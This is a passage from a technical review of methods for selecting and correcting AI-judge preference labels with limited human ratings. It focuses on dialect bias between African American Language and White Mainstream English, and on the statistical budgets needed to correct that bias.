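| All human labels, original | 51.0 | 59.4 |

With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. On TL;DR, all rows except RLTHF's are within one point of each other, so the labels made little detectable difference there. On HH-RLHF, the policy tuned on GPT-4o's labels was no better than its starting model, and RLTHF's policy was clearly better.

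RLTHF beats training on the full set of human labels by about two standard errors on each dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which keeps noisy pairs out of the reward model's training data. Another possibility is that relabelling everything with one reward model produces simpler, more uniform preferences that a small policy learns more easily and that happen to match Claude's. Only human evaluation could show whether people would prefer the RLTHF policy.

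### Why a consistent bias can look safe

Nobody seems to have tested RLTHF on dialect. What follows is reasoning from the rules of the method, not a finding.

RLTHF looks for pairs on which the reward model and the label disagree, so it has the same weakness as the noise filters described earlier. Once the reward model has learned a consistent bias against dialect, labels that favour dialect look wrong. The filters would discard those labels, but RLTHF could reverse them.

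Suppose the quarter contains 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, one in AAL and one in WME, and that people would split evenly between them. GPT-4o chooses the WME answer in 950 pairs. The reward model learns a gap of 2.94 in favour of WME, so the 950 labels that favour WME have a gap of +2.94 and the 50 that favour AAL have a gap of −2.94. If the first bend in the curve is at +2.5, the method treats the 950 as reliable and trains on them again. It flips the other 50, so all 1,000 labels now favour WME, and no human rater has seen any of these pairs.

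A milder bias causes a less obvious problem. If GPT-4o chooses WME in 700 of 1,000 pairs, the gaps are +0.85 and −0.85, so nothing gets flipped. Raters start at the bottom of the list, so they first review the 300 pairs labelled in favour of AAL. Being indifferent, they choose WME in 150 of them. If the budget runs out there, 850 labels favour WME, up from 700, because people reviewed only the pairs in which the judge had gone against its bias. Rating 300 random pairs would have reduced the number to 640.

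The rest of the method works against this effect. Counting each human label four times lowers the share favouring WME to 68 percent, and the share falls to 50 percent if the filter also drops the other 700 AI labels. RLTHF could therefore correct a mild bias, depending on where the filter cuts, while making a strong one complete. Real pairs also differ in quality, which would spread out the gaps and send a few more of the biased labels to human raters.

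Before the first round, Xu and colleagues have people label a small sample of the confident pairs, less than 0.1 percent of the data, and treat low agreement with the judge as a sign that it has misunderstood the task. They found no such case. On HH-RLHF, 0.1 percent is 161 pairs. If one confident pair in 100 mixes the two dialects, a sample of that size would contain one or two such pairs on average, too few to change the overall agreement noticeably, and would have a one-in-five chance of containing none. The check can therefore catch a badly worded prompt but will almost certainly miss a bias confined to a small group.

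A developer could use the same check for dialect bias. A classifier would select 100 confidently labelled pairs with one response in AAL and the other in WME, and AAL speakers would rate them without seeing the labels. If nearly all the labels favour WME and the speakers split evenly, 100 ratings are plenty to reveal the difference. The experiments could not have shown this failure, because the flips had already replaced any human choice to which the reward model gave a low probability.

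### Asking how sure the judge is

A more direct approach is to send people the pairs on which the judge is unsure. This works only if the judge's uncertainty is informative, and the evidence for that is weak. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions gave no information about a die, but only 15 when they described the die's bias almost completely and its predictions were nearly perfect. Collecting extra labels for the dice with the lowest stated confidence worked no better than choosing dice at random.

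Uncertainty also has two sources, and human labels reduce only one of them. If 100 people have rated a pair and split evenly, one more rating teaches the developer almost nothing. If nobody has rated it and the judge is guessing, one more rating is valuable. Both pairs look like 50–50 cases. Lail separates them with the identity

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + ignorance of how people would vote,

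and sends people the pairs with the largest second term.

To calculate that term, Lail treats the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 80 percent of people will prefer the WME answer, and its prediction is worth five labels. That counts as four votes for WME and one for AAL. If two of five real raters then choose WME, the combined estimate is six votes out of ten, or 60 percent. The more votes a pair has in total, the less ignorance remains. The model uses the developer's existing labels to learn how much weight to give each prediction.

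Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs rather than on preference data. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With a budget of 10 percent of the pairs, choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, too close to 15.0 for the experiment to show a difference. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the sentences, so the ignorance rule's choices depended almost entirely on the label count.

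Besides the judge's own signals, the method can use the distance between a new pair and the pairs people have already labelled, which could help with the blind spot. If raters had seen few pairs in AAL, a new one would be far from the others and could be sent to a rater even when the judge was certain. In a simulation where the judge's confidence was worthless, a moderately good signal of this kind raised the method's advantage over choosing by total uncertainty from 3.6 to 23.5 percentage points. Nobody has shown the same gain with real preference pairs.

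Other measures of a judge's uncertainty have similar limits. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's verdicts with disagreement among people. The correlation was weak at best on 961 comparisons of chatbot answers and absent on ratings of verbosity. *SCOPE* (2026) has the judge abstain when it is uncertain and gives statistical guarantees for the remaining verdicts, but it also cites evidence that a judge's confidence changes with the kind of text. If such a guarantee holds on average across all pairs, a judge can meet it while mislabelling most of the few pairs written in dialect.

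*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a more capable AI judge instead of human raters. This requires no human labels and may fix errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it can't fix a preference that both models share.

### Looking for disagreement among judges

A developer can also have several judges label each pair and send human raters the pairs on which the judges disagree. This can expose a bias that only one judge has. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four models it compared favoured longer responses, while the fourth, from Skywork, did not. Those four models would therefore often disagree on pairs with one long and one short answer.

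AI judges agree with each other more often than people do. In *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed on over 90 percent of 300 sampled pairs, while human raters agreed on almost 80 percent. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used three more models to re-annotate 2,400 responses to legal questions, then rebuilt the preference pairs from the new annotations. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7 percent of pairs and switched in 1.2 percent. Sending only the switched pairs to people would require few human labels, but it would not correct errors that the judges shared.

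Adding more AI judges provides less information than one might expect. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested AI judges on human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight judges predicted those preferences less accurately than one small Qwen model trained on human preferences.

Sending people only the pairs on which judges disagree can reduce a bias the judges share, but most of it may remain. Suppose three judges each choose the WME answer in 90 percent of equally good mixed pairs, independently of one another. All three choose WME in 73 percent of the pairs, and they disagree in 27 percent. If people label the disputed pairs and split evenly, 86 percent of the final labels favour WME, compared with 97 percent under a majority vote of the judges. If the judges' errors are correlated, as these studies suggest, they disagree on fewer pairs and the rule removes less of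 the bias.

The judges' scores can be more useful than their votes. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges and estimated how each judge would score the items if order had no effect. Even after this correction for order, the judges differed systematically from people. They describe all the judges' scores as combinations of a few patterns, then use human comparisons to find the combination that best matches people.

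Using patterns from the judges reduces the number of human labels needed. With N items and n human comparisons, the expected error from human labels alone is about (N − 1)/(2n). With d patterns from the judges, it is about d/(2n) + Δ, where Δ is the error that remains because no combination of the patterns reproduces human preferences exactly. For 50 items, three patterns and 500 human comparisons, the expected error is about 0.049 without the judges and 0.003 + Δ with them, so using the judges lowers the error if Δ is below 0.046. With 5,000 comparisons, Δ has to be below 0.0046, because more human labels reduce the other error terms but not Δ. Cai and colleagues therefore adjust how heavily their method relies on the judges.

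The same reasoning applies to dialect, although the researchers didn't use it that way. If three judges agree about quality but give WME bonuses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, subtracting one judge's scores from another's leaves only the difference between their bonuses. A few human comparisons of mixed pairs can then show how large the bonus should be. If all three judges give a bonus of 1.0, no combination of their scores separates dialect from quality, and the error stays in Δ. A developer therefore needs a panel of judges with different degrees of bias, even if all of them are biased in the same direction.

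### Starting from errors that people have found

The methods so far infer errors from how models behave, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from errors that people have found. Human raters at Skywork AI first label a varied set of pairs, and the developers test the current reward model on them. For each pair the model gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs from a large unverified pool. For each pair it gets right, they retrieve fewer if it was more confident. For example, they retrieve four if the model gave the correct response a 60 percent chance of winning, and one if it gave a 90 percent chance. Similarity depends on the conversation and on a set of tags, which include the type of task and how controversial it is.

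Of these methods, this one comes closest to choosing pairs by content, and it can find errors that RLTHF misses because the reward model is confident about them. A reward model that favours White Mainstream English will misjudge human-labelled pairs in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) chose the AAL answer, and the search will then find more pairs like them. But the first human-labelled set has to contain such pairs, and the tags don't include dialect.

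AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The developers measured each step's contribution in the first of eight rounds, using the reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Adding human-labelled examples to the AI judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using AI judges alone.

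The gains also depended on what information and tools the raters had. In a separate test with a baseline benchmark score of 71.0, judgments from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. When raters also saw the tags and a guideline for each pair, both written by a model, the gain was 1.1 points. Adding search engines and AI assistants brought it to 3.2 points. Part of that gain probably comes from better fact-checking, but the benchmarks can't show whether the assistants also moved raters' preferences closer to an AI model's, as suggestions did in the experiments described earlier.

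The blind spot returns in the later, automatic stage. To process the remaining millions of pairs, Liu and colleagues keep every label that matches the current best reward model's ranking and send only the others to AI judges. If the reward model is already biased toward WME, labels with the same bias pass without review.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for a different conflict, between the reward model and the policy. They send the responses with the greatest conflict for further feedback, and report better results on two tasks even when the reward model was biased. How well this works for dialect bias would depend on the policy. Elle found that language models tend to predict AAL less well than WME before any tuning, so a policy that rarely writes AAL may not conflict with a reward model that gives it lower scores.

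### Filling the gaps with simple rules

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) used weak supervision, which does not involve selecting pairs for human raters. They kept the original labels for 1 to 10 percent of each large dataset and labelled the rest with simple rules, such as preferring the longer response. A statistical model combined the rules according to their estimated accuracy. The added labels improved reward models that started with few original labels, but helped less when there were more original labels.

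The rules were poor substitutes for human raters. On HH-RLHF, choosing the longer response matched the human label 52 percent of the time. The most accurate rule, choosing the response with fewer words from a list of offensive terms, matched it 60 percent of the time but applied to only 1.3 percent of pairs.

Those word lists also provide some rare evidence about sensitive content. In a sample of the human-labelled HH-RLHF data, listed obscene and vulgar words appeared 402 times in rejected responses and 285 times in chosen ones. In one version of UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, they appeared 70 times in rejected responses and 101 times in chosen ones. The prompts and responses differ between the datasets, and HH-RLHF deliberately includes hostile conversations, so the reversal doesn't show that AI judges tolerate such language more than people do. Word lists are also risky for dialect.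 A list that includes words that are ordinary in AAL will consistently mark down AAL answers that use them, and RLTHF would treat those consistent errors as reliable.

### Results by dialect or sensitive topic

A search of this research found no selection method whose results are broken down by dialect. There is little evidence on sensitive topics. HH-RLHF contains many harmful requests, but Xu and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for the whole dataset. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.7 percent on the safety part of a benchmark, compared with 93.3 percent for its earlier model of the same size. But the newer model was trained on 26 million pairs, and the developers don't report how much of the gain came from human labels.

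Until such results exist, a developer who uses a selection method can protect small groups by reserving some of the human labels for them. RLTHF used roughly 9,700 human labels on HH-RLHF, and 5 percent of those would cover about 480 mixed AAL and WME pairs. The developer would draw these pairs at random from the whole range of reward gaps, including pairs on which every model agrees. This many ratings would be enough to estimate, to within about 4.5 percentage points, how often people choose the WME answer.

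The random draw matters because the judge's errors on pairs selected for being doubtful don't represent its errors on other pairs. *Metric Match* (2026), which proposes a better way to choose texts for checking a judge, notes that bias correction usually relies on a random subset. Residual correction uses such a subset, and it can also correct the many biased pairs that no person has rated.

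## Correcting the judge statistically: how many ratings a dialect group needs

In residual correction, people rate a random sample of the pairs that the judge has labelled. The developer estimates the judge's average error from this sample and subtracts it from the results for the whole dataset. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the underlying method, which combines a few measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. Its confidence intervals hold without any assumptions about that model, so they hold even if the judge is badly biased, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which features the judge favours.

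### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 mixed pairs, each with one answer in WME and one in AAL. The better answer is in WME half the time, so careful raters would choose WME in 50 percent of pairs. The judge chooses it in 70 percent. The developer draws 400 of the pairs at random, and people rate them without seeing the judge's labels.

| | People chose WME | People chose AAL |
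|---|---|---|
| Judge chose WME | 184 | 100 |
| Judge chose AAL | 20 | 96 |

In this sample, the judge chose WME in 284 pairs (71 percent) and people chose it in 204 (51 percent), so the judge's average error is 20 points toward WME. Subtracting this from the judge's 70 percent on the full dataset gives 50 percent.

If the developer had only replaced the judge's 400 labels with the human ones, WME would still win 69.2 percent of the pairs.

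### Correcting the training loss

Xia and colleagues apply this subtraction to the DPO loss, in a method they call Debiased DPO:

corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label).

The first average covers all the AI-labelled pairs, and the second covers only the pairs with both labels. The weight w is 1 when both sets of pairs come from the same source.

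The mixed pairs show why this works. Let d be the reward gap in favour of the WME answer, and suppose it is the same in every pair. Changing a label from AAL to WME changes the DPO loss by exactly −d. If the judge's average error toward WME is e, the correction adds e·d to the loss. The slope of the corrected loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.7 + e, which is zero when σ(d) = 0.7 − e. With e = 0.2, the policy learns a preference of 50 percent, so d is zero.

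The weight w matters when the human ratings come from another dataset, whose responses a different model may have written. For each response, Xia and colleagues divide its probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses by its probability under the model that wrote the human-rated ones. They multiply the two ratios in a pair to get w. Suppose the first model writes half its answers in AAL and the second only a tenth. Based on dialect alone, a mixed pair gets a weight of (0.5/0.1) × (0.5/0.9), or about 2.8. A pair with both answers in AAL gets a weight of 25, so a few such pairs can dominate the correction. If the second model never writes AAL, the human-rated data has no AAL answers to weight. The weights adjust only for the responses, so a developer needs separate weights if the two datasets have different mixes of prompts.

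Xia and colleagues prove that the average reward of the tuned policy falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

(1/βε) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights) ],

where N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n the number of human-labelled pairs, ν the rate of disagreement between judge and humans, v a measure of the policy's complexity, and ε a lower limit on certain probabilities and weights. More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second depends on the human labels, and it halves if disagreement falls from 40 to 10 percent or if the developer collects four times as many human labels. Because of the unknown constant, the formula can't give a number of ratings. It also concerns the average reward over all prompts, which would hardly change if the policy did badly on the 1 percent written in a dialect.

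The correction can also make training unstable. When the judge chose the WME answer in a pair and the rater chose the AAL one, the corrected loss keeps falling as the policy makes the AAL answer more likely relative to the WME one, so a policy flexible enough to treat that pair separately could lower the loss without limit. The proof avoids this by assuming bounded rewards and a policy of limited complexity, but a developer with few human labels would have to watch for overfitting to the disputed pairs.

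In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that earlier corrections of this kind have high variance when human labels are scarce. Their method adjusts the strength of the correction automatically during training, and it outperformed the earlier methods with RLHF, DPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning method. A weaker correction is less noisy but leaves more of the judge's bias. If the developer sets one strength for the whole dataset, it could be too weak for a small group on which the judge is unusually biased.

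### What the tests measured

To test Debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40 percent of the labels in three datasets to imitate an AI judge. They then restored the true labels on a random 20 percent of the pairs. They compared the corrected policy with one trained on the same mixture of labels without correction and one trained on the true labels for every pair.

They also ran a dialogue test that used a real judge, the small model Qwen3-1.7B, instead of random flips. A larger Qwen model supplied the "human" labels, and the two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs.

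The table gives win rates in percent. In the sentiment test, where the task was to continue a film review positively, the opponent was the policy before DPO. In the other tests, the opponent was a reference response from the dataset. Temperature controls how varied a policy's responses are.

| Test | Before DPO | Plain mixing | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | n/a | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
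| Summarization, temperature 0.1 | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Summarization, temperature 1.0 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 49.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Dialogue with a real judge, temperature 0.1 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Dialogue with a real judge, temperature 0.7 | 50.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 |

The correction clearly beat plain mixing in every test. But most of these results come from tests with random flips rather than systematic bias, so they show that the method can recover a weakened signal, not that it can remove a preference for WME.

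The test with a real judge partly answers this objection, because a small model's errors are unlikely to be purely random. But in that test, at a temperature of 0.1, the correction closed only 60 percent of the gap between plain mixing and all true labels, compared with 92 percent in the dialogue test with random flips. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference. Xia and colleagues didn't measure any particular bias, such as a preference for length, before and after the correction.

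People supplied the true labels for summarization and for the dialogue tests with random flips. For sentiment, GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, and a sentiment classifier decided the winners. In the test with a real judge, the larger Qwen model supplied the true labels and also graded the policies. The results of that test therefore show a policy moving toward another model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

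The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the 20 percent of pairs with true labels. With 40 percent of the AI labels wrong, such a policy might have done at least as well as the corrected one. Without it, the tests can't show how much the AI labels added to the human ones.

Xia and colleagues also propose Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), which doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the tuned policy's response to the original policy's, subtracts the judge's weighted error, and tunes the policy to increase the result. Errors in the judge's preferences and in the weights enter DIPO's error bound only as a product, so their effect is small if either the preferences or the weights are accurate. The drawback is that the policy has to generate new responses, and the judge has to compare them, throughout training.

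On the sentiment test, DIPO won 87.4 percent of comparisons, compared with 79.9 percent for plain mixing with the same kind of training and 96.4 percent when all labels were true. A version that gave the human labels extra weight won 89.6 percent and also beat standard DIPO in all the other tests. Language models supplied the "human" labels in every DIPO test.

### A budget for one dialect

The number of ratings a developer needs depends on how precisely it wants to know the judge's error. Score each mixed pair +1 if the judge chose WME and the rater chose AAL, −1 if it was the other way round, and 0 if they agreed. The average is the judge's signed error. If the judge and the rater disagree on 30 percent of pairs, the variance of these scores is at most 0.30, so the 95 percent margin of error with n pairs is

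1.96 × √(0.30/n).

The margin reaches 5 percentage points at about 460 pairs. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so the same 460 ratings can be a large share of one group and a small share of another. The table shows this for a dataset of 100,000 pairs, along with what a uniform audit would achieve if people rated a random 5 percent of them.

| Mixed pairs in the dataset | 460 ratings as a share of the group | 460 ratings as a share of the whole | Mixed pairs in a 5% audit | Margin from the audit |
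|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | too few pairs | n/a | 5 | 48 points |
| 1,000 (1%) | 46% | 0.46% | 50 | 15 points |
| 5,000 (5%) | 9.2% | 0.46% | 250 | 7 points |
| 10,000 (10%) | 4.6% | 0.46% | 500 | 5 points |

RLTHF's 6 to 7 percent is a share of the whole dataset, so it can't be compared directly with any of the group shares.

If mixed pairs make up 1 percent of the data, a uniform audit of 5,000 ratings includes only about 50 of them, which leaves a margin of error of 15 points. Those 50 pairs would reveal a 20-point error about three times in four, but the estimate would be too rough to correct the error well. Getting 460 mixed pairs from a uniform sample would take about 46,000 ratings. A developer who can identify mixed pairs with a classifier, and check its choices, can collect the 460 directly.

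The figure of 460 rests on several assumptions:

- The judge and the raters disagree on 30 percent of mixed pairs. At 10 percent disagreement, about 150 ratings would be enough, and at 50 percent the developer would need about 770. The rate for mixed pairs could be higher than the judge's overall rate, so a small pilot should measure it.
- The developer draws the pairs at random from the group, and the raters are competent in AAL and work independently of the judge.
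- Each rating is independent of the others. If ten people rate 46 pairs each and differ in taste, the estimate is less precise. With a correlation of 0.05 between one person's ratings, the margin grows from 5 to 9 points.
- The results have to apply to new pairs of the same kind. If the developer wants to know only the average error in the 1,000 pairs it already has, about 320 ratings are enough.

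The same calculation works for sensitive content. For prompts about self-harm, for example, the signed error could measure how much more often the judge chooses a refusal over a direct answer than qualified raters do. But each group needs its own ratings, so five dialects and three kinds of sensitive content would take 8 × 460, or about 3,700.

### Why five points may not be enough

A margin of 5 points is common in surveys, but it can leave a large effect when β is small. If people would split evenly on the mixed pairs and the developer's estimate is wrong by the full margin, the corrected labels favour one dialect by 55 to 45, a reward gap of 0.20. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that dialect by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4.

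| Margin (points) | Pairs with both labels | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | about 490 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 115 | 58 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 460 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 2.2 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 11,500 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

The table shows the edge of the 95 percent range, so most estimates would be closer to the true value. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. The remaining error can favour either dialect, whereas the judge's bias always favoured WME. Still, the developer should choose the margin and β together. Replacing every AI label with a human one wouldn't avoid the problem, because even 1,000 human labels measure an even split only to within about 3 points.

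### When the error varies within the group

An average can hide different errors on different topics. Suppose half the mixed pairs are about legal questions, where the judge chooses WME in 90 percent of pairs, and half are casual conversation, where it chooses WME in 50 percent. People would choose WME half the time on both, so the judge's average error is 20 points. If the developer subtracts 20 points from the preference for WME in every pair, the legal pairs still favour WME by 70 to 30, and the casual pairs now favour AAL by 70 to 30.

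The Debiased DPO loss can do better than a flat subtraction because it compares the two labels pair by pair. If the policy can treat the topics separately, it can learn a correction of 40 points for legal questions and none for conversation. But each correction uses only half the ratings. With 230 pairs per topic, the margin is 7 points, and with four equal topics it is 10. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach to model evaluation, building limits on the judge's false-positive and true-positive rates into the estimate and allowing those rates to differ between parts of the data.

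Related groups can also help to estimate each other's errors. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, first correct the estimate for each group using its own human labels, then pull the result toward the value that a shared model predicts for the group. The weight on the group's own estimate is

(variance between groups) / (variance between groups + variance of the group's estimate).

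Suppose the judge's errors average 8 points across dialects, with a standard deviation of 10 points between dialects. An estimate of 20 points for AAL from 50 ratings gets a weight of 0.625, so the smoothed estimate is 15.5 points. With 460 ratings, the weight rises to 0.94 and the smoothed estimate to about 19 points.

Kawano and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark and on conversations with a deployed AI agent, where they knew every outcome. Smoothing gave more accurate estimates than using each group's labels alone, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The researchers estimated average performance, not a judge's bias. A judge may treat AAL unlike any other variety, and smoothing would then pull a correct estimate toward the wrong value, most strongly when AAL has few ratings.

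### Weighting a sample that favours dialect

Collecting extra ratings for a dialect leads to overcorrection if the developer pools all the human labels without weighting them. Suppose people rate 460 of the 1,000 mixed pairs and 1 percent of the other 99,000 pairs. Mixed pairs then make up 32 percent of the 1,450 human-rated pairs but only 1 percent of the dataset. An unweighted Debiased DPO loss would apply the correction for dialect about 32 times too strongly. With a 20-point error, the loss would push the policy toward AAL without limit.

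The standard remedy in survey statistics is to weight each rated pair by one divided by its chance of selection. Here, a mixed pair gets a weight of about 2.2 and every other pair a weight of 100, which restores the original proportions. Alternatively, the developer can calculate a separate correction for each group and average them, weighted by group size.

Both approaches require known selection probabilities. Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for satisfaction, to show what happens when these probabilities are ignored. They drew samples in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates stayed biased as the samples grew, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time. Prediction-powered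 inference didn't fix this, because the error in the sample no longer matched the error in the full dataset. The same problem affects a developer who estimates the judge's error from user complaints.

### How many human labels the judge can save

If the only goal is to estimate how often people prefer WME, AI labels may not help much. In the example where people choose WME half the time and the judge chooses it in 70 percent of pairs, human labels alone give a margin of 5 points with about 384 ratings. Residual correction needs about 400, because the judge's errors vary slightly more than the human labels do. (The earlier figure of 460 allows for the worst case at 30 percent disagreement, in which the errors don't lean either way.)

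*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, in both parts of the calculation. A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the original correction. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, so the developer can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance. In the example, the best λ is about 0.48. At that weight, the judge's thousands of labels reduce the number of human ratings needed to about 310, which is about 75 fewer than without the judge.

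Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do much better with a random sample of yes-or-no labels. The most that AI labels can do is multiply the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.19 and the factor is 1.24. If people split evenly and the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, the judge has to agree with them on about 85 percent of pairs to double the value of each human label.

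The paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", refers to a narrower result. The factor is never more than two when the evaluated model's accuracy on the task is at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores. Dorner and colleagues found that the factor was usually below two on real benchmarks and exceeded two mainly when strong judges evaluated much weaker models. The ceiling of two doesn't always apply to preference labels, because comparing two answers may be easier for a judge than writing a good one. The limit from the correlation still applies, including within each dialect group if the developer samples the groups separately.

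*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a practical gain of similar size. The task was to measure how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries alone would have achieved. Only 3,000 AI-labelled queries, or 100 for each human-labelled one, worked almost as well.

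These limits apply to estimates of a single average, such as a win rate or the judge's preference for WME. Training a policy also requires information about thousands of individual answers, such as which advice about a deposit is sound. The judge's labels can supply much of that information, while the human ratings correct the judge's preference for WME.

Human ratings are needed even when the judge's agreement with people is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on 90 percent of cases can be biased by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, because its errors may all favour the same side.

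### What AI labels alone can't reveal

Some methods try to remove a bias without human labels. They add a term for the suspected feature to the Bradley–Terry model, estimate it from the judge's own comparisons, and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons can't determine this term if every answer has its own unknown quality. A judge that treats a WME answer as 1 point better than an AAL answer gives the same verdicts whether the WME answer really is better or the judge is biased.

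The researchers confirmed this with 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing the bias term did not affect how well the statistical model fitted the data, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Any estimate of the bias therefore came from the model's built-in assumption that quality is unrelated to the feature.

That assumption can do harm. On a set of machine-written summaries where people tended to rate longer ones higher, the method found 52 percent of the best summaries without a length correction and 43 percent with one. Similarly, the policy may give worse legal advice when it writes in AAL. A correction based on the same assumption would then treat that real difference as bias and raise the scores of bad answers.

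One solution is to have the judge compare two versions of the same content, as with counterfactual pairs. Xu, Zeng and colleagues did this with short and elaborated versions of each answer. Both versions have the same quality score, so the judge's preference between them shows the effect of elaboration, and more pairs make the estimate more precise. For dialect, the developer would pair an answer in WME with a faithful version in AAL, but would still need AAL speakers to find out whether they share the judge's preference.

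Another option is to use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one did. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But helpful corrections passed only 34 percent of the time with ten labels and 59 percent with 40. A developer who tests a dialect correction with a handful of ratings could easily leave a real bias in place.

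Combining several judges doesn't remove the need for human ratings either, unless one judge's errors give no information about another's once the true answer and the observed features of the text are known. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to correct AI labels using several imperfect sources and no human labels, but its method requires this condition. Judges that share a preference for WME would probably violate it, because they would make the same mistakes on the same pairs.

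### Rating the answers the judge rejected

Pre-ranking can make residual correction impossible for some answers. If a judge drops every AAL answer before people see the candidates, those answers have zero probability of being selected for human rating, so the developer can't weight them by the inverse of that probability. A correction based on the remaining answers could show an average error near zero even if the judge had rejected every AAL answer because of its dialect.

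The developer therefore has to keep the rejected answers and send some of them to raters. In the earlier example with four answers in each dialect, 57 percent of random pairs were mixed. At that rate, leaving about 800 prompts out of the ranking would supply the 460 mixed pairs. The judge also labels these pairs so the developer can compare its choices with the raters'.

Those labels would correct the judge's choices within pairs, but they wouldn't restore the AAL answers missing from the other prompts. The randomly drawn pairs therefore also have to go into the training data, weighted to reflect how often such pairs would have occurred without the ranking.
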